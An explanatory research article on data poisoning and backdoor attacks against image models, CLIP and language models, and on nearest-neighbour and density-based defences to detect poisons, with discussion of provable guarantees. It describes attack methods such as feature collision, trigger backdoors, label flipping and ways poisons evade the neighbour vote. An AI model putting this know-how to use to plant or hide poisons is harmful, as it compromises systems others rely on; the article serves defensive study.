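# Detecting Poisoned Training Data by Nearest Neighbours, and the Lipschitz Assumptions That Could Guarantee It

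## What is being asked?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. An image classifier, for example, is trained on a large collection of pictures, each with a label such as "frog" or "airplane", until its answers agree with the labels. An attacker who can add pictures to that collection, or alter a few already there, can change what the trained classifier does. These planted or altered examples are called poisons. One family of defences tries to find poisons before training by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, the examples most like it, and discarding any example that does not fit. In some experiments these tests have caught almost every poison. The harder question is whether anyone can prove that they will, and what such a proof would have to assume about the data.

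The attack is practical because modern training sets come largely from the open web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset for training image models, by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to. An attacker also doesn't always need many poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whose training data included documents where gibberish followed a chosen phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest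 model's training text. That model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it.

### Poisons with false labels and poisons with true ones

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to make the model perform badly overall, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. Attacks are harder to detect when the model works normally except on a few inputs the attacker chose or inputs that contain a secret pattern.

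An attack of the latter kind is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*. They took a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs, and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The network they trained on the mixture classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures, its average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on whether the sticker was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

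These poisons can be spotted by eye because their labels are false, as when a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human, and the damage comes from small changes to the picture. Understanding how such small changes can do damage requires looking inside the network.

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. The list from an inner layer, often the last one before the network picks a label, is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number (2,048 for the network in the next example). This space is called the latent space, and the function that sends an input x to its point φ(x) is called the representation map. Training tends to put pictures of the same class, such as frogs, near each other in the latent space. But φ is complicated enough that it can send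 two pictures that look nothing alike to nearly the same point.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this. The attacker picks a target t, say a photograph of a fish that the finished classifier should mistake for a dog, and a base b, an ordinary photograph of a dog. An optimisation procedure then looks for the picture x that makes

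‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

as small as possible. The left-hand term is small when x lands close to the fish in latent space, the right-hand term is small when x still looks like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. An honest labeller sees a dog and labels it "dog". A classifier that learns to answer "dog" at that point in latent space will then tend to answer "dog" for the fish next to it.

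In their main test, Shafahi and colleagues kept the early layers of a network fixed and retrained only the last one, on 900 dogs, 900 fish and a single poison. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and the retrained network misclassified every one. Accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average. This setting makes the attack look stronger, since the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 pictures and could fit almost anything. When they retrained every layer, they used about 50 poisons per attack and reached success rates of up to 60%. A single poison did little there, because retraining changed the early layers until the poison moved back among its own class. This also matters for detection, because a poison that stands out under one φ may not stand out under another.

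The fish carries no sticker, so this attack is not a backdoor. But an attacker can combine the two ideas by putting a trigger only on pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to output. Closer inspection does not help much against any of these clean-label attacks. Han and colleagues report an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those that altered the picture but not the label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that defences against such poisons have to look for oddities in the representations, because simple label checks will not find them.

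### Neighbours, false alarms and misses

A defender can look for poisoned examples by measuring distances in latent space. An example's k nearest neighbours are the k examples in a reference set whose points lie closest to its own. The reference set may be a collection the defender knows to be clean or the rest of the suspect training data. The doctored dog from the attack above has mostly fish for neighbours, so its label differs from most of theirs. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test based on this mismatch, which flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours.

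Any such test can make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of poisons that it does not flag. Flagging nothing brings the first to zero and flagging everything brings the second to zero, so a claim about a detector needs both rates. Peri and colleagues tried their test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, against 16 batches of 50 poisons made with Shafahi and colleagues' method. With k = 5,000, it caught 799 of the 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean pictures.

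At a false alarm rate of 0.6%, removing 50 poisons from 50,000 pictures means throwing out about 300 clean ones. That loss is trivial for training a classifier. But if a person had to inspect every flagged example, the false alarms would be a burden, which grows as poisons get rarer. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents with 250 poisons, the same rate would produce 600,000 false alarms, or 2,400 for each poison.

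### A measured rate and a guarantee

The figure of 799 out of 800 is a measurement that holds for those poisons on that dataset. Seven years later, Han and colleagues ran the same test on CIFAR-10, again with k equal to the number of pictures per class, but with a different setup and 500 poisons per run. Against the same kind of attack, the test caught an average of 34 to 115 of the 500, depending on how far the attacker could alter each picture.

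The comparison is a little unfair to the test. Peri and colleagues counted only batches of poisons that had succeeded against an undefended network, whereas in the newer runs the undefended attack worked only 15% to 35% of the time. A poison that never got near its target probably sits among its own class, where it passes the vote and does little harm. The test can also miss most of the poisons and still make the attack fail much more often. Han and colleagues tried a stronger method, gradient matching, which succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials without a defence. The neighbour test found at most 56 of its 500 poisons on average, but the attack's success rate dropped to between 5% and 10%. A guarantee would therefore have to specify whether the test catches the poisons or stops the attack. Still, the 2019 figures gave no reason to expect a detection rate below a quarter, and a real attacker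 can choose the setup the test handles worst.

A guarantee is a theorem that if the clean data have a certain property and the attacker keeps within certain limits, the test misses at most a stated share of poisons and flags at most a stated share of clean examples. It covers every attack that meets these conditions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. When the conditions fail, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the test still performs well.

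Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, make the case for wanting one. They argue that a defence with a guaranteed detection rate might be preferable to one that merely seems to work, even if the latter seems to work better, because the guarantee lets an organisation put a number on its risk. The alternative they describe is "endlessly keeping up with an attacker's next clever trick". They also see the obvious difficulty, which is that an attacker may find ways to violate whatever a guarantee assumes about the attack. This is a reason to prefer assumptions about the clean data, over which the attacker has much less say. (Less, but perhaps not none: if the defender computes φ with a network that trained on the poisoned data, the attacker has had a hand in the latent space as well.)

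### The suggestion of January 2025

The main theorem of Esfandiari and colleagues concerns a statistical test that compares data with data the defender already trusts. They raise the nearest-neighbour idea only in their closing section, as possible future work. They suggest that some assumption on the distribution of the data, "for example, Lipschitz", might make it possible to prove a guarantee for detection methods that use distance in a latent space, such as a k-nearest-neighbours test. They add that such a result might let their own test start from a smaller set of clean data, and perhaps from none for some classes of poison.

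That last hope would be very useful if it came true, because people are bad at spotting clean-label poisons. This makes it hard to certify data as clean, and mistakes can do serious damage. Han and colleagues cite a finding that five representative defences that rely on a trusted clean set collapse when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. Esfandiari and colleagues say they know of no lower bound on the amount of clean data their approach requires.

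The word "Lipschitz" refers to a limit on how fast a function can change. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two points u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × (distance from u to v).

With L = 2, the values of f at two points 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2, and at two points 0.01 apart by at most 0.02. No L works for a function that jumps from 0 to 1, because points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together.

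Such a limit might help a neighbour test because it restricts how much label probabilities can differ between nearby points. Suppose f(u), the probability that a clean example at point u in latent space has the label "frog", is 0.9 at some point. With L = 2, it is at least 0.7 everywhere within distance 0.1, so a clean example in that region is more likely than not to be a frog, and one labelled "airplane" is suspicious. Without any limit, the probability could be 0.9 at one point and 0.1 at another right beside it, and near neighbours might not help predict the label. The value of L means little without the scale of the distances. If the nearest neighbours are 0.5 away rather than 0.1, L = 2 rules out nothing, because it allows the probability to change by 1, its whole range.

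Esfandiari and colleagues do not say which function is to be Lipschitz. It could be the frog probability, the density of the data in the latent space, or the map φ. They give no theorem or proof sketch. Turning their suggestion into a definite claim means choosing the function and the size of L, limiting how many poisons the attacker may plant and where, and deciding whether the reference set may contain poisons. The question is whether any such set of assumptions yields a useful bound on both misses and false alarms, and whether the latent spaces of real networks satisfy those assumptions.

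## How does a vote among nearest neighbours expose a poison?

The idea of discarding examples that disagree with their neighbours is much older than poisoning attacks on neural networks. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) used it to improve a simple classifier that gives each new example the label of the nearest stored example. Such a classifier copies that label even when most other nearby examples have a different one. Wilson therefore edited the stored examples beforehand, deleting each one whose label differed from the majority label of its three nearest neighbours.

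Suppose that 80% of the examples in some region belong to class A and 20% to class B, and that the neighbours of every example there follow the same proportions. If an example is kept only when at least two of its three nearest neighbours share its class, an A example is kept with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90, and a B example with probability about 0.10. B's share of the remaining examples is only 2.8%, so the classifier now predicts A almost every time, which is the best prediction it could make in that region.

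However, the rule deletes 26% of the region's examples, and nearly a third of those are A examples that happened to be outvoted by their neighbours. None of the data is poisoned, so every deletion would be a false alarm. If the proportions were 99% and 1%, the rule would delete only about 1%. A vote among neighbours therefore removes many more clean examples where classes overlap than where they are well separated.

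Wilson proved that as the number of stored examples grows, the edited classifier's error rate settles at no more than 1.149 times the lowest rate any classifier could reach. Using twenty neighbours instead of three lowers that factor only to 1.066, which is why three seemed enough. The proof assumes that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. An attacker who chooses where to put examples breaks that assumption, so the bound is no longer guaranteed when the data is poisoned.

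The rule is still used for ordinary data cleaning, typically with three neighbours. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey, notes that when one class is rare, practitioners usually apply the rule only to the common class, because rare examples often have mostly common-class neighbours and the rule would remove them. The same problem arises when a poison's target belongs to a small class, as discussed below.

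### The vote in latent space

Peri and colleagues' test, Deep k-NN, applies Wilson's idea to a network's latent space. The defender uses the network's last inner layer to compute φ(x) for every training example x, then finds each example's k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. An example stays if its label is the most common among its neighbours, or tied for most common. The defender drops the rest and trains the model on what remains.

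The vote is suited to detecting feature collision, the attack on the dog and fish classifier described earlier, because the poison is a picture labelled "dog" whose vector lies among the fish. It is also suited to a related attack, the convex-polytope attack, in which several poisons surround the target in latent space instead of landing on top of it. If a network's last layer labels all the surrounding points "dog", it must also label everything between them "dog", because the region a linear layer gives to any one label is convex. In both attacks, the poison carries one class's label but lies among another class's vectors. The vote detects this mismatch, which the attacker needs in order to move the boundary around the target.

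### How many neighbours to use

Suppose a poison labelled "dog" lies among fish, with one other poison labelled "dog" nearby. With k = 5, its nearest neighbours are four fish and the other poison. The vote is 4 to 1 for "fish", which doesn't match the poison's label, so the defender drops it.

If the attacker plants four such poisons very close together, then with k = 3 each poison's neighbours are the other three, all labelled "dog". The poison's own label wins the vote 3 to 0, so it passes. A clean fish beside the cluster may also have three "dogs" as its nearest neighbours, in which case the defender keeps the poisons and throws out the fish. Raising k to 9 adds six fish to each poison's neighbours, which outvote the three "dogs", so the test catches the poisons again.

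Let m be the largest number of other poisons that can be among an example's k neighbours. If all the clean neighbours share the target's label, there are at least k − m of them, and they outvote the poisons whenever k − m > m, that is, when k > 2m. Peri and colleagues state the rule in terms of the total number of poisons: choose k greater than twice that total. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since a poison is not its own neighbour. (Their own illustration, with two poisons and k = 3, breaks the rule as stated and still works.)

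The rule can fail when the clean neighbours have different labels. Suppose there are five poisons and k = 11, which satisfies the rule. A poison's neighbours could be the four other poisons, all labelled "dog", along with three fish, two birds and two frogs. "Dog" has no majority, but it is still the most common label, so the poison goes undetected. Peri and colleagues point out this problem and report that it did not arise in their experiments, where a poison's neighbourhood usually contained only two labels. The rule can also fail if some of the clean neighbours are real dogs, because their votes add to those of the poisons, and no rule that counts only poisons can account for them.

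The defender also doesn't know how many poisons there are. A natural response is to make k large, but then a good picture from a small class can lose the vote. In a class of 50 pictures, each picture has at most 49 neighbours with its own label. With k = 100, at least 51 of its neighbours come from other classes, and the picture can lose if most of those belong to a single class.

### The original experiments

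Peri and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on CIFAR-10, and in both they trained the network that supplied φ on clean data before adding any poisons. For the feature-collision test reported earlier, they then retrained this network briefly on the filtered mixture. In that test, k was 5,000, far more than twice the 50 poisons in a batch.

The convex-polytope experiment used 48,000 pictures to train the network and only 500, 50 per class, for the final round of training, which the attacker could poison. Each attack used one of 102 sets of five poisons. The experiment covered eight network designs, two of which the attacker had not used in preparing the poisons. With k = 50, the test removed all 510 poisons.

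The nearest-neighbour vote was compared with other ways of filtering the data. The L2-norm test removes the examples farthest from the average vector of their class. A one-class support vector machine fits a boundary around the bulk of each class and removes the examples outside it. Random removal served as a control.

| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed (of 800) | Clean pictures lost | Convex polytope: poisons removed (of 510) | Clean pictures lost |
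|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label vote test | 799 | 0.6% | 510 | 4.3% |
| L2-norm test | 395 | 1.0% | 509 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 114 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 47 | 10.0% |

The vote stopped every attack in both sets, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean pictures. That is about 21 out of 500 to remove five poisons, or roughly four clean pictures for each poison. The random control removed fewer than one in ten of the polytope poisons, yet a third of the attacks failed. With only five poisons surrounding the target, losing even one can make the attack fail, so a filter's success against this attack is partly due to the attack's fragility.

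They tested different values of k with 50 pictures per class and five poisons. The defence came close to its best success rate at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and stopped every attack on all eight networks once k exceeded 50. A combined score for misses and false alarms peaked when k was between one and two times the class size. The final model's accuracy began to slip when k exceeded twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times that size. They recommended setting k between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class, which is practical because it doesn't require a guess about the attacker.

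That advice assumes classes of similar size. If the target's class has only ten pictures, it can get at most ten votes, whatever the value of k. Peri and colleagues tested this by shrinking the target's class while leaving the others at 50 pictures each, with k = 100. The defence began to fail when the target's class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the others. To remedy this, before holding the vote they copied the examples in each small class until all classes were the same size, so that ten pictures, for example, became 50. With this change, the defence stopped nearly every attack at every level of imbalance.

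How well the remedy works depends on which class is small. The experiment shrank only the target's class. If the poisons carried the label of a small class, copying would multiply their votes too, and we can't tell from this experiment how well the test would then work.

A year later, *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the defence against a stronger polytope attack that puts the target near the middle of the surrounding poisons. A large enough k still stopped the attack completely. But the defence had to discard 5% of the training data to remove poisons that made up 1% of it, so four in five of the discarded pictures were clean, much the same ratio as before. The paper also identified two weaknesses in the vote. If the poisons outnumber the clean members of the target's class, they can win the vote. And if the target belongs to none of the classes in the training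 data, as with an object the attacker wants to get past a classifier, no single class surrounds the poisons and outvotes them. The defender then needs a much larger k and loses more clean data.

Peri and colleagues' defence relies on the two attacks clustering in latent space, and they warned that it "may not be as effective" where that clustering is absent. They offered it as a strong, simple baseline and called for more sophisticated attacks to test it.

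### Results since then

The October 2026 comparison by Han and colleagues, part of which appeared earlier, is the most direct test of how well the baseline has held up. The CIFAR-10 ranges below cover three limits on how much the attacker could alter a picture, with 20 trials at each limit.

| Attack | Poisons caught (of 500, average) | Clean pictures removed (average) | Attack success without the test | Attack success with the test |
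|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34–115 | 187–188 | 15–35% | 0–10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 65–219 | 187–188 | 95–100% | 0–20% |
| Gradient matching | 19–56 | 186 | 75–100% | 5–10% |

The number of clean pictures removed hardly changes from one attack to another, although the miss rate does. About 187, or 0.4% of the clean data, seem to lose the vote whatever the attacker does, presumably because they resemble another class. The false alarm rate here therefore appears to depend almost entirely on the clean data and φ, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a guarantee about it.

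The misses were not due to a small k. With 500 poisons, k = 5,000 is five times what the rule requires, and fellow poisons could supply at most 499 of any poison's 5,000 neighbours. The poisons that passed almost certainly had many clean pictures of their own class nearby, a case the rule leaves out. The earlier explanation for feature collision, that such poisons never got near their target, doesn't work as well for the bullseye attack. That attack succeeded in nearly every undefended trial, yet the vote found fewer than half of its poisons. Perhaps a minority of the poisons caused most of the attack's effect, and the vote removed those. The results also varied widely, with an average of 219 and a standard deviation of 124 at the loosest limit.

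On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, the test did worse. It caught 78 of 250 bullseye poisons and removed about 143 clean pictures. The attack's success rate fell only from 30% to 20%, a difference of two trials out of 20. The trained model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%, which is odd because losing about 220 of 100,000 pictures should not do that much harm on its own.

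The method Han and colleagues propose caught at least 480 of the 500 CIFAR-10 poisons on average in every setting. But it starts with 22 examples that someone has already verified, including two confirmed poisons, whereas the label vote needs none. The vote discarded the fewest pictures of the filters they compared on these attacks. EPIC, another filter that needs no verified examples, removed more than 9,000 pictures in some settings and about 20,000 in others.

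Han and colleagues also remark that the vote has no advantage when the attacker can change labels. That seems too pessimistic, since Wilson's rule catches a mislabelled example surrounded by examples of another class. Dey and Islam (2026) studied such a case in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using a backdoor attack called FLIP that leaves every picture untouched and changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. On one pair of classes, trucks and deer, a network trained on those labels classified 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer.

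Their score for each picture is the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label, so the vote becomes a sliding scale. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean picture, for which guessing gives 0.5. When they computed φ with a network trained on the poisoned labels, with dogs relabelled as cats, the score's AUROC was 0.546. With DINOv2, a public image network trained without any labels, it was 0.967. With the original network design trained on clean labels, it was 0.995. A network that has learned to call certain dogs cats tends to move their vectors in among the cats, where the neighbours agree with the false label. The clean starting network in Peri and colleagues' experiments was therefore doing a good deal of the work. (How far other learned representations keep poisons apart from clean data is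 a separate subject, which comes later.)

Taken literally, the rule that k must exceed twice the total number of poisons would have required k above 3,000 here, yet k = 20 worked well. This is because m depends on where the poisons are, and the total only limits how large m can be. Of the 1,500 flipped labels, 1,416 were on dogs, or 28% of that class. If these were spread evenly, a mislabelled dog surrounded by other dogs would have about six mislabelled dogs among its 20 neighbours, too few to win the vote. A guarantee would therefore benefit from a limit on how many poisons can lie close together, which is harder to promise than a limit on their total.

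Detection with an AUROC of 0.967 was not enough to produce a safe model. After Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 pictures with the highest scores and retrained, the network still classified 54% of triggered dogs as cats, down from 95%, compared with 6% for a network trained on clean labels. For trucks and deer, removing 2,981 pictures cut the rate from 99.7% to 8.6%. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, most of which is easy, but a defender deletes only from the top, where clean pictures that look like another class are mixed in with the poisons.

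They also estimated how many labels an attacker who knows about the vote could flip undetected. For each ordered pair of classes, they counted the pictures of the first class that could take the second class's label and still have at least half of their 20 neighbours agree with it. The count was 265 for dogs labelled as cats and zero for trucks labelled as deer. When they let the attacker flip only labels that would pass the vote, the attack's success rate on the truck and deer pair fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Of the 90 ordered pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, though they trained networks for only one of these. The count is a minimum because it assumes that the neighbours have clean labels, and nearby pictures with flipped labels can help one another pass the vote.

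Shielding of this kind is central to Beta Poisoning, an attack that Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) examine in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. The attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, and its poisons form a tight cluster near the centre of the opposing class. Their nearest neighbours are mostly other poisons with the same label, as in the k = 3 example above, and in these experiments poisons made up 20% of the data. Gulciftci and Gursoy hold two votes, one among an example's near neighbours and one among twice as many, and flag the example if the winners differ. For a poison, the smaller vote goes to the poisons' label and the larger vote goes to the label of the surrounding class.

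This test caught every poison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 98% of them on CIFAR-10, using two classes from each dataset. But only 55% of the flagged examples on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10 were poisons, because the winner of the vote also tends to change as the circle widens around clean examples near the boundary between two classes. A simpler test that ignored labels and flagged any example unusually close to its neighbours made no errors on either dataset once its threshold was tuned.

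## What can distance, density and neighbour rank reveal that labels cannot?

A label vote uses distances only to choose an example's neighbours, and ignores how far away those neighbours are. It also needs labels, which many training sets, such as collections of captioned web pictures, lack. Other tests measure how far away the neighbours are, how crowded a region is compared with its surroundings, or how an example's neighbours change from one layer of a network to the next. Each test works only against attacks that produce the particular pattern it detects.

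### Too far from the neighbours

An attacker who wants to ruin a linear classifier has good reason to plant extreme examples. The classifier adds up an example's features, each multiplied by a weight, and training adjusts the weights to keep the total error small. An extreme example with a wrong label causes such a large error that training moves the boundary between the classes a long way to reduce it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, showed this with two clouds of 25 points and one poisoned point that an optimiser could place anywhere in a square. The optimiser put it on the edge of the square, well away from the genuine examples with the same label.

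Their defence starts from a small set of trusted data, split by label. An example's score is its distance to the fifth nearest trusted example with the same label. The threshold comes from the trusted examples' own scores. If it is set at their 99th percentile, for instance, about 1% of clean examples should exceed it. The defence uses labels to choose which trusted examples to compare against, but it takes no vote among the neighbours.

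Paudice and colleagues measured distances between raw features rather than in a latent space. On the Spambase email dataset, poisons amounting to 20% of the training set raised a classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and their filter reduced it to 11.4%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the same share of poisons raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.0%. This is still nearly twice the rate without an attack, so the filter probably missed some harmful examples.

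The filter did much worse against an attacker who only changed labels. At the same poison rate, randomly flipped labels raised the error on Spambase to 18.0%, and a faster version of the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. Against the extreme poisons, that version reduced the error to 11.6%. An email with a flipped label is still an ordinary email, and some spam resembles legitimate mail closely enough to pass for it. Label flipping was slightly less harmful than the extreme poisons to an undefended classifier but more harmful to a defended one. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and escaping detection.

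### Too close to the neighbours

Beta Poisoning is an attack whose poisons cluster near the centre of the opposing class. The attacker makes each poison by mixing several genuine examples of that class, then adjusts the proportions until the mixture lies where the class is densest. Mixtures of many examples tend to land near the class average, so repeating the procedure gives almost the same point each time.

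Gulciftci and Gursoy's proximity test computes an example's average distance to the nearest 10% of the suspect dataset and flags the example if the average is below a threshold τ. The test needs no trusted examples because it compares each example only with the suspect data. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a poison's nearest 10% could consist entirely of other poisons.

Even a lone poison at the centre of a class would be unusually close to its neighbours. If x and y are independent draws from a class with average μ, then

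E‖x − y‖² = 2 E‖x − μ‖²,

where E denotes the average over draws. Class members are therefore about √2 times as far from one another as they are from the centre, at least when distances don't vary much. Real pictures rarely sit at the centre, because an average of many airplanes doesn't look like any particular airplane.

The perfect scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 required a τ between about 3 and 5. Lower values missed poisons, and higher values flagged clean examples. Gulciftci and Gursoy found this range by checking against the true list of poisons, which a real defender doesn't have. They also expect the test to perform worse on datasets whose clean examples are packed more densely. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it missed 3.4% of the poisons and raised no false alarms.

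An example with a large k-th neighbour distance will usually also have a large average distance to its neighbours, if both are measured against the same suspect dataset. A test for distant examples and a test for close ones therefore rank the data in roughly opposite orders, and a defender searching for outliers would rate a Beta poison among the safest examples. The defender could set a threshold at each end and accept false alarms from both. But flipping the label of a genuine picture does not change its distances to the rest of the data, so the picture would usually fall between the two thresholds.

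### Sparser than the surroundings

A single distance threshold can't suit every part of a dataset. In a web collection, pictures of dogs may lie close together while clean pictures of a rare insect lie far apart. A threshold low enough to catch a poisoned example near the dogs would also flag the insects. Relative density tests avoid this by comparing an example's k-th neighbour distance with the same distance for its neighbours.

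*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to CLIP, a method that trains two networks on pictures with captions. One network turns pictures into vectors, the other turns captions into vectors, and training moves each picture's vector towards its caption's vector. There are no class labels, so a label vote is impossible. An attacker can install a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of the training pairs.

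Write d(q) for the distance from an example q to its k-th nearest neighbour. Their main score, the simplified local outlier factor or SLOF, is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) × the sum of d(q)/d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q.

If q's k-th neighbour is 6 away and each neighbour's own k-th neighbour is 2 away, SLOF is 3. A score near 1 means q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the estimated intrinsic dimension near the neighbour o, because the number of points within distance r grows roughly as r to the power D when the data vary in D independent directions. With D = 10, a distance ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a density ratio of about 58.

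Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on the poisoned data, using 2.3 million pairs from the public dataset CC3M, then scored each picture against a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16. Pictures that share a trigger cluster in latent space, away from clean pictures. In the full dataset, a poison might have hundreds of others nearby. But at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison's sixteenth neighbour is almost certainly a distant clean picture. Random batches thus keep m, the number of other poisons among the neighbours, small. They also make the neighbourhood much wider than it would be with k = 16 in the full dataset, since 16 out of 2,048 is the same share as about 18,000 out of 2.3 million.

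The results below are for SLOF with two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned examples.

| Attack | Poison rate | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: false alarms | Transformer: AUROC | Transformer: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch as trigger | 0.01% (transformer: 0.1%) | 0.999 | 0.25% | 0.964 | 22.9% |
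| Same patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 0.971 | 11.2% | 0.715 | 79.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture as trigger | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.884 | 62.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.987 | 4.4% | 0.862 | 56.1% |
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 0.01% | 1.000 | 0.06% | 0.985 | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50 these are very good results for such rare poisons. But at a false alarm rate of 0.25%, a defender would discard about 5,700 clean pairs to catch roughly 220 poisons. The test was much less reliable with the transformer, although the attack that left captions unchanged succeeded only 19% of the time on that network. Adjusting for local density didn't always help. On the transformer, the plain k-th neighbour distance beat both SLOF and DAO on five of the ten attacks, including the overlaid picture, where its AUROC was 0.997. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50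 and then training whatever network the defender wants.

Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two detectors designed for labelled data. Those times exclude training the initial CLIP model, which took about 100 processor-hours. To test whether detection stopped the attacks, the researchers deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model. Attack success rates, which had been between 67% and 100%, fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks and to 9.6% and 15% for the other two. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, probably because many of the deleted pairs were useless, such as notices that an image was no longer available.

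The scores also revealed 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These had created a backdoor, though nobody seems to have planted them as an attack. When Huang and colleagues recovered a cake-like pattern from their trained model and added it to unrelated pictures, the model matched 92% of those pictures to the cake caption. A pattern recovered from a public model trained on a larger dataset worked 99% of the time.

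A relative density test can fail when the poison rate rises. With the patch trigger and k = 16, SLOF's AUROC fell from 0.999 at a poison rate of 5% to 0.63 at 10%, where each batch contains about 200 poisons. Raising k to 256 restored it to almost 1. The 5% result is surprising, because a batch at that rate still contains about 100 poisons, enough for all 16 of a poison's nearest neighbours to be poisons too. The poisons were presumably farther from one another than clean pictures are, so SLOF could still detect them at that rate even if their neighbours were poisoned.

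Another score reversed direction as the poison rate rose. Huang and colleagues scored each picture by the estimated intrinsic dimension around it, treating high values as suspicious. The score's AUROC was 0.993 at a poison rate of 0.01%, but only 0.003 at 1%, where nearly every poison scored lower than nearly every clean picture. At that higher rate, a defender who deleted the highest-scoring pictures would have removed clean data and kept the poisons. Whether high or low scores are suspicious therefore depends on the poison rate, which the defender doesn't know.

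A defender can also measure density without comparing different examples. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a way to test inputs to a trained image network. The defender hides more and more of one image and records its vector at each stage. When a trigger dominates the network's response, the vectors stay unusually close together at first, then change abruptly partway through the sequence. The defender groups the vectors using a radius based on how tightly the early ones cluster, and flags the image if they form more than one group. A larger radius causes fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors.

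### Rank from layer to layer

These scores all come from a single set of vectors. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* that an attacker who controls training can make poisoned and clean inputs hard to separate by distance in any one such set. Their test, TED, instead follows an input through the network's layers. It checks inputs to a trained model, so it can detect a backdoor in use even if the poisoned training data is no longer available. The defender needs a small clean reference set and access to every layer.

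Suppose a backdoored network labels a truck with a trigger as "deer". At each layer, the defender sorts the clean examples by their distance from the input and notes the position of the first deer. A genuine deer might have ranks of 6, 3, 1 and 1 at four successive layers, as the network gradually gathers deer together. The truck might have ranks of 6, 40, 35 and 1, because it travels with the other trucks before the trigger moves it among the deer. In symbols, if the predicted label is c, the rank at layer l is

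R_l(x) = the smallest j such that the j-th nearest clean example has label c.

Each input has a list of ranks, one per layer. The defender uses principal component analysis to find the few main ways in which these lists vary among clean examples, then reconstructs the new input's list from those patterns alone. A large reconstruction error means the input's ranks don't fit the patterns found in clean examples. The defender flags the input if the error exceeds a threshold chosen to limit false alarms on the clean set.

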